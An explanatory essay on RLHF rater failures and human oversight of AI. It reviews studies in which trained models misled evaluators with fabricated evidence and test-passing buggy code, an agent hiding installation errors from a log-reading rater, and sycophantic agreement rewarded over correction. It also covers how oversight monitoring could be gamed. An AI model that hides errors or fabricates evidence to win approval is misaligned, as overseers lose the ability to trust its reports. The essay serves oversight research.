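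For the model trained on Arena votes, almost all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. The approval rate plus the evaluators' error rate, minus the share of correct outputs, is twice the share of outputs that were wrong and approved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, gives the change in correctness as −1.8 points. The share of outputs that were wrong and approved therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) ÷ 2 = 9.3 points, while approval rose by 9.4 points. Evaluators had become worse at telling right from wrong, because if they had only become more generous, they would have approved more correct outputs too.

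Wen and colleagues describe how the errors changed. The earlier reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which evaluators spotted easily. The later model's arguments were consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence, including economic statistics that led one evaluator to agree with a wrong answer. The earlier model's faulty programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, while the later model's could pass all of an evaluator's tests. In one case, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's own tests and the later one 26.8%, but only the later one passed the evaluator's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

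The programming experiment comes closest to the argument above, because its reward came from a simulated rater whose only failing was that it missed faults. Wen and colleagues had seen in a pilot that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so their simulated rater rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and missed every fault those tests didn't expose. Its verdicts correlated with people's (0.59) nearly as well as people's did with each other's (0.63). When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

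### A reward model that had not read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading experiments and found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the passage.

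The code cut the passages so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model in training also lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model picked the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. If a model can't find the answer and whatever assigns its reward can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

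Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the language model with a newer one that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or the original prompts as well as on the missing text.

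They explored only the programming experiment and did not repeat the human evaluations or the other reading experiment. They found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

The original researchers replied that they meant the reward model to be unable to check the article, because real evaluators don't have time to check a long one either. They also said that shortened inputs are common in practice. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentioned this choice. They add that in the earlier research the paper was modelled on, judges who couldn't read the passage had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

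The paper presented its experiments as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They are now weak evidence for that, but still decent evidence that if a reward model can't detect most errors, training on it can lead to errors that people also miss. The reward models in the experiments couldn't detect most errors, and attentive, paid people noticed errors less often in the models trained on them. When the reward model was given the passage, training made the model more accurate instead.

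### Raters who see only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this conditional claim a mathematical form. It models raters who see only part of what an AI agent did, guess at the rest, and judge the agent by the value they expect its work to have. These raters are never reluctant to penalise a flaw and never enjoy one.

In one example, an agent has to install some software, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log then contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one with a visible error, and training on those ratings teaches the agent to hide its errors.

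More generally, every piece of work has a true value and an apparent value, which is what the rater believes it to be worth. Lang and colleagues define

overestimate = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimate = max(0, true value − apparent value)

so that apparent value minus true value always equals the overestimate minus the underestimate. RLHF finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value. If that isn't also the behaviour with the highest true value, it looks better than the truly best behaviour and is worse. The difference between apparent and true value must then be larger, which can only happen if the average overestimate has gone up, the average underestimate has gone down, or both.

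Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when an agent gains apparent value by making raters overestimate it more, and "overjustification" when it does so by making them underestimate it less, at the expense of true value. For example, an agent that has installed something successfully may print a long log that nobody wants, because a suspicious rater would take silence to mean that it skipped the job. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace hidden errors with tedious proof of good work.

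If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, and raters are certain of their verdicts, the average overestimate is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved (false positives), and the average underestimate is the share that are right but rejected. In the Arena version of the reading experiment, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, so apparent value rose by 11.2 points relative to true value. Most of that increase, about 9.3 points, came from raters approving more wrong answers, and the other 1.9 came from their rejecting fewer right ones.

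The theorem applies to training with unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, and it doesn't predict how large either effect will be. It also has an exception for a rater who knows exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasons perfectly. Such a rater would not be fooled on average, because they would correctly estimate how often an empty log means a hidden error. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic, and knowing the agent's behaviour would be especially hard during training, when it keeps changing.

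### Agreement that earns a higher reward

The best evidence on flaws that people tolerate or like concerns sycophancy, which users often rate highly. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed with the mistake earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

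They then tested whether this predicts the effect of optimisation. One method that takes little compute is Best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. A larger N produced more sycophantic answers on questions where agreement earned more reward, and fewer on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it.

Raters can prefer agreement to correction in most comparisons without giving agreement the higher average reward, because the Bradley-Terry model gives great weight to lopsided votes. Suppose that agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, and 1% in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. The average reward gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Correction earns slightly more reward on average because the one flaw that almost everyone notices and rejects outweighs the nine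 mild preferences for agreement.

Sycophancy seems to fit the prediction that forgiven flaws stay visible, since the reply openly endorses the user's mistake, but some raters may not have noticed the mistake. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters might favour agreement either because they find the supportive reply kinder, even though they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake.

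The researchers suggest a way to test whether raters favour agreement because they share the mistake. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies, and weaker when somebody else does. The researchers have not run this comparison. The argument could be tested directly by training one model on ratings from people who miss a flaw and another on ratings from people who forgive it, then measuring how visible each model's remaining flaws are. None of these studies did this.

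### Choices that people did not recognise as swapped

A rater's explanation of a choice may not supply the missing reason. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how closely people keep track of their own choices by adapting the "choice blindness" experiments to AI ratings. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair. After ten of the choices, a new page presented an answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Four of those ten pages showed the answer they had rejected.

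Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps and missed the rest. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One of these 39 had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but was then shown the rejected answer instead, which confused Lucifer with a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The participants failed to object that an answer wasn't the one they had picked. They could only know this from memory, because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side, so the result doesn't mean that raters miss 91% of flaws. The swaps also wouldn't have spoiled any training data, because a rating platform records the choice when the rater makes it.

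In 34.5% of the swaps, participants' reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen. In 21% the reasons fitted the answer swapped in for it, and in 35.5% they were too vague to fit either. Nine participants who had never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed a swap and kept quiet, though others may only have worked it out when the questionnaire prompted them. The main lesson for developers is that a rater's written reason is weak evidence of what led to the rating.

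### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also tested what happens when some of the recorded choices are wrong, whatever the cause. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic, swapped the winner and the loser in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result.

The smaller model's average reward gap between the better and worse answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when 32.6% were wrong. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of unseen comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. It hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong.

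Accuracy hid the damage because it records which answer scores higher but not by how much. If a share s of labels is swapped at random, an answer that truly wins a share p of the votes appears to win

50% + (1 − 2s) × (p − 50%)

The sound answer that wins 70% of votes has a reward gap of 0.85. If 24% of labels are wrong, it appears to win about 60%, and the gap halves to 0.42. The sound answer still scores higher, so accuracy is unchanged.

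A smaller gap weakens the training signal, and errors in the reward model can more easily reverse it. With 10% of labels wrong, Wu's smaller model disagreed with its clean counterpart on 11% of comparisons. As the labels got worse, its scores also depended more on answer length. When Wu used the reward models for Best-of-N, the benefit shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and at 50% the chosen answers were no better than random ones. Each reward model's own scores still rose with N. At 50%, however, accuracy had also fallen to chance, so a developer would have noticed that failure.

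Random swaps are a milder test than real missed flaws, which are concentrated in comparisons where the difference is hard to see. When Wu swapped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest reward gaps, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

Wu also did not change the labels in the test comparisons. In practice, the same kind of raters often supply both the training and the test labels, so both contain the same mistakes. In the earlier example, where 20% noticed the flaw and the rest liked the style, the flawed answer won 56% of the votes. A reward model that prefers the flawed answer would agree with 56% of the test labels, compared with 44% for one that prefers the sound answer. A developer who chose between them on accuracy would keep the model that prefers the flawed answer.

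## Rating and oversight procedures that target each failure

Developers can't tell from the votes which flaws raters missed and which they noticed but didn't penalise, so any remedy has to change how people rate outputs. More time, relevant expertise and narrower questions can help raters notice flaws. Separate error reports, fixed penalties and pay can make the flaws they notice more likely to count against the output.

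### More time, better-matched raters and one claim at a time

Extra time helps only if raters use it to gather evidence and judge that evidence fairly. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and still did no better than GPT-4, whose answers they were checking. The evaluators on Wen and colleagues' reading task used all three minutes they were allowed, so they might have gained more from a longer limit. A fair test would assign time limits at random. It would also include sound outputs, because raters with nothing left to check may start objecting to things that are fine.

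Expertise helps raters recognise what the evidence means. In Popov and colleagues' translation study, experts found more of the major errors than people with no translation training. But the expertise has to match the claim being judged. All 12 experienced teachers in the *EduPanel* study accepted a mistaken account of cell division. A simple safeguard is to let raters answer "I can't judge this" and pass the output to somebody who can. Google's contract raters could add a note saying they couldn't judge an output, but this helps only if the developer excludes their score from the accuracy data.

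Splitting an answer into claims makes it harder for a rater to skip one. The bus-refund answer might become a list of ten statements about delays, deadlines and contact details, with the phone number as a separate statement. The rater marks each one true, false or unverifiable and pastes in the source.

Requiring raters to paste a source matters as much as requiring the list. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up, but the workers still missed most of the factual errors. Raters who have to supply a source must either open one or leave a visible blank.

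Checking answers claim by claim also produces more false alarms. If a rater wrongly flags 2% of true claims, a sound answer with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% chance of getting at least one false flag. A second rater could check the flagged claims before they count, which takes much less work than checking every claim again. Checking individual claims won't reveal that an answer left out an application deadline, and it can miss contradictions between claims that look plausible separately, so somebody still has to read the whole answer.

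### Letting a rule set the penalty

Suppose a rater notices that the phone number is wrong but still wants to give the answer a 4 out of 5. The developer can ask the rater only to list the errors and say how serious each one is, then calculate the score with a formula. If the formula deducts two points for a serious error, the answer gets at most a 3, however much the rater liked the rest. Professional translation annotators work this way when they use MQM.

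A rater who knows the scoring formula can get around it by calling an error minor or leaving it off the list. Developers can make this less likely by hiding the formula from raters. They can also ask for a source or a short reason when a rater accepts a claim, so that accepting a claim takes work, as reporting an error does.

The overall score is also worth collecting. Kocmi and colleagues' annotators often lowered it for damage they hadn't highlighted, and a score calculated from the highlights alone would have left that damage out. Mismatches between the two measures are also informative. A rater who reports a serious error but gives a 5 is either reluctant to penalise it or giving credit for other merits, while one who reports nothing but gives a 2 has a complaint that isn't on the list.

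OpenAI used a fixed penalty when it had people rate summaries of news articles for research on RLHF. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints the instructions. A summary with anything the article didn't support, however small, could get at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy, and one with a substantial unsupported statement was to get a 4.

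When two or more people rated the same summary, their accuracy scores were identical in 68.5% of cases, differed by one point in about 9%, and differed by more in 22.6%. Small disagreements usually outnumber large ones, but the rule could easily produce the opposite pattern. A rater who finds an unsupported statement can give at most 5, while one who finds nothing wrong will normally give 7. Much of the disagreement may therefore have arisen because one rater noticed a flaw that another missed, although raters can also disagree about whether an article supports a statement.

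The limit did not apply to the overall quality rating, where raters could weigh accuracy as they liked, so a developer who trained a model on the overall ratings would get little benefit from the limit.

Written severity scales are meant for raters who notice the same flaw but honestly disagree about how bad it is. A scale can define each level by its consequences, for example "a user who relied on this would miss the deadline". Definitions alone don't produce agreement, since annotators using MQM often disagreed about severity even when they marked the same place. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point to exam companies, which train and calibrate large pools of career raters, and cite research that found few large differences in severity among these raters. Training doesn't always work that well, as the German writing test showed.

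### Paying for errors, and paying for correct verdicts

A bonus for each confirmed error affects how sure raters need to be before they report one, as well as how hard they look. Suppose a rater earns b for a confirmed report, loses f for a rejected one, and thinks the flaw is real with probability p. Reporting pays on average when

p × b > (1 − p) × f, which means p > f ÷ (b + f)

If raters earn a $1 bonus for each real error they report and there is no fine for false reports, they gain by reporting everything. With a 25-cent fine for each false report, they gain on average by reporting anything that is more than 20% likely to be an error. A $1 fine raises that threshold to 50%.

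Paying raters for correct verdicts discourages objections when flaws are rare. Rater A from the earlier table has a d′ of 1.39. If 5% of outputs are flawed, A earns the most with a criterion of ln(95 ÷ 5) ÷ 1.39, or about 2.1. A would then approve nearly every output and object to only about 8% of the flawed ones.

Paying raters for accuracy also can't make up for missing evidence. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts but still approved most of the wrong answers they saw from the trained models.

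Someone also has to confirm the errors that raters report. If that person rejects reports of flaws that are hard to see, raters will learn to report only the obvious ones.

Any of these incentives may just make raters stricter, which leads them to reject many more sound outputs when most outputs are sound. Suppose rater A rates 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are flawed. With the original criterion, A catches 20 flaws and objects to about 48 sound outputs. With a neutral criterion, A catches 38 flaws and objects to about 228 sound outputs. A therefore rejects about ten more sound outputs for every extra flaw caught, which may be acceptable for medical advice but not for holiday suggestions.

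A test that counts only the flaws raters catch would therefore make almost any instruction to be stricter look successful. Few of the experiments described so far also counted false alarms. Two that did were OpenAI's bug-finding experiment, where human reviewers filtered out some of the critic's invented bugs, and Recchia and colleagues' first study, where two-sided arguments seemed to improve participants' judgement, not just make them stricter.

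### Planted test items

A developer can monitor raters' hit and false-alarm rates by mixing test items into their ordinary queue. Some of these items contain a planted flaw, and others are sound outputs that experts have checked carefully. If raters also score each item, the developer can measure how much those who reported a flaw penalised it by comparing their scores for the flawed item with their scores for similar sound items.

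In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting errors, which they call canaries, in the work of AI agents in this way. An organisation could respond to missed canaries by giving the overseer a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues do not test the proposal in the paper, but Evans and colleagues' mammogram study offers a precedent.

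The number of items needed is larger than one might expect. If raters flag 30 of 50 planted flaws, the hit rate is 60%, and a 95% confidence interval is roughly

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 60% ± 14 points

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Getting within 5 points takes about 370 planted flaws. If the hit rate fell from 60% to 45% between one batch of 50 and the next, the drop could still be chance.

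Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate set of sound outputs. If raters flag 5 of 100, the rate is too close to zero for the simple confidence interval formula to be reliable. The Wilson interval is a better method and gives a range of about 2% to 11%. If raters flag none of 60, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

Suppose a rater judges 100 outputs a day and 2% of them contain a planted flaw. Collecting 50 results for that rater would take 25 working days, which is too slow to catch a bad week as it happens. A team of 20 would produce 370 results in just over nine working days. Planted items are therefore better for monitoring a team or comparing two procedures than for judging one person quickly.

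Raters may also learn to recognise the test items, because planted errors may be cruder than natural ones, items may be repeated, or colleagues may discuss them. The hit rate would then rise even though raters noticed no more flaws in ordinary work. Developers can make test items harder to recognise by using real errors that were discovered late, matching them with sound outputs of the same kind, and retiring items after a few uses. They can also have experts re-examine a random sample of ordinary outputs to check whether raters catch natural flaws about as often as planted ones.

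Even well-hidden test items may change what they measure. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so planting many flaws could improve detection and overstate how well raters would do without them. Feedback on the results may also help raters, as it seems to have helped Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers.

Mitchell and colleagues add that watching overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance. Raters would then have a reason to concentrate on spotting the tests. Their proposal to watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same has a similar problem, because an overseer who knew about this check could leave the page open without reading it.

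### Correcting scores for harsh and lenient raters

Repairing the scores with statistics would be cheaper than using test items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried this on 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to OpenAI's news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them AI models, along with human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. Raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7.

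The researchers used a version of the many-facet Rasch model set out earlier. In this version, each rater has their own step difficulties τₖ, so the model can represent a rater who avoids both ends of the scale. Most raters were near average in severity. Three were consistently lenient, three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

The correction changed the ranking. On raw averages, T5 ranked first among the AI models, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead developers to choose the wrong model.

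The new ranking is less secure than that suggests. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated. A uniformly harsh rater would have lowered all 19 scores by similar amounts, so correcting for general harshness should hardly change the order. Part of the change in ranking also appeared in a simpler model that didn't adjust for raters. The researchers fitted their model to each source separately because they couldn't get a combined version to work, and they don't explain how they put the separate results on a common scale. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

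Even a perfect correction for rater severity cannot reveal a flaw that nobody noticed. Suppose three raters give a sound answer 5, 4 and 3, then miss the flaw planted in an altered version and each give it the same score as before. A model that corrects for severity can show that the first rater is lenient and the third severe, but it will estimate the same quality for both versions because their scores are the same.

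Correcting for rater severity can even hide a flaw that one rater noticed. If one rater in five opens the sources and marks down false claims while the other four approve them, that rater's average will be lower, and the model will estimate that the rater is severe. The correction will then raise the score of any answer that only this rater scored. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether Rater 10 was harsh or noticed faults that the others overlooked.

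High agreement between raters would not show whether they fail to notice flaws or fail to penalise them. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes the general point that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy.

### Overseers who are allowed to say no

People who approve an AI's decisions can fail in the same two ways as raters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. Overseers may fail to detect a wrong output or fail to intervene effectively. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the first of these failures.

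The European Union's AI Act covers both halves for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, companies must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand the system's limits, monitor it and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
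- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The first three abilities help overseers notice problems. The other two give them the power to act, but not necessarily the willingness. An employee with a stop button may hesitate to press it if their manager complains whenever anyone does. Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping oversight away from people who benefit when the AI's work goes through, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Objections also have to reach someone who will act on them, which did not happen when OpenAI's testers felt uneasy before the GPT-4o update.

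Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A legal briefing, The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

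Checking compliance with human oversight rules is a separate problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An assessor using a checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button without learning whether anyone would notice a reason to press it. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

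An experiment could measure both failures. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans, and tests its doctors on 100 old scans that the tool has read wrongly. The doctors say that 60 of the readings look wrong but override only 30. The hospital should find out why half the recognised errors went through, and might discover that an override needs a senior colleague's signature. If the doctors had recognised only 30 errors and overridden all of them, removing the signature requirement would not lead to more overrides.

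For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each checker performs like rater A and either can block the match, together they would stop 64% of false matches instead of 40%, and about 10% of true ones instead of 5%. This assumes that they make mistakes independently; if the same lookalikes fool both, the second checker stops no additional false matches.

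### Whether agents wear their overseers down

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can stay good at overseeing AI agents under current designs. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and keeps asking the user for permission. The user is supposed to check the work but also wants it finished. After enough harmless requests, many people stop reading them. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at spotting mistakes in it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983.

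If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training a model, a tired user's click counts as much as a careful one's. Training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. The earlier RLHF experiments make it plausible, since training against a reward that missed errors produced work whose errors people also missed.

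They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, often through many steps that the user has to keep track of. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but point out that explanations take attention to read and can be wrong.

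Asking for permission differently might keep users more involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One only asks the user to confirm a proposed action. The other returns control to the user, who can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. The second option probably makes it harder to approve an action unread, but it takes longer, and people may learn to click through it too.

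Usage data from Anthropic give mixed evidence on whether oversight declines steadily. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The Singapore document interprets this as oversight changing form with experience rather than disappearing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

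The interruptions suggest that experienced users remain willing to stop the agent. They are weak evidence about noticing, because nobody knows how many errors users missed. Some of the increase is also to be expected from the change in working style, since users who no longer approve each step in advance have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one.
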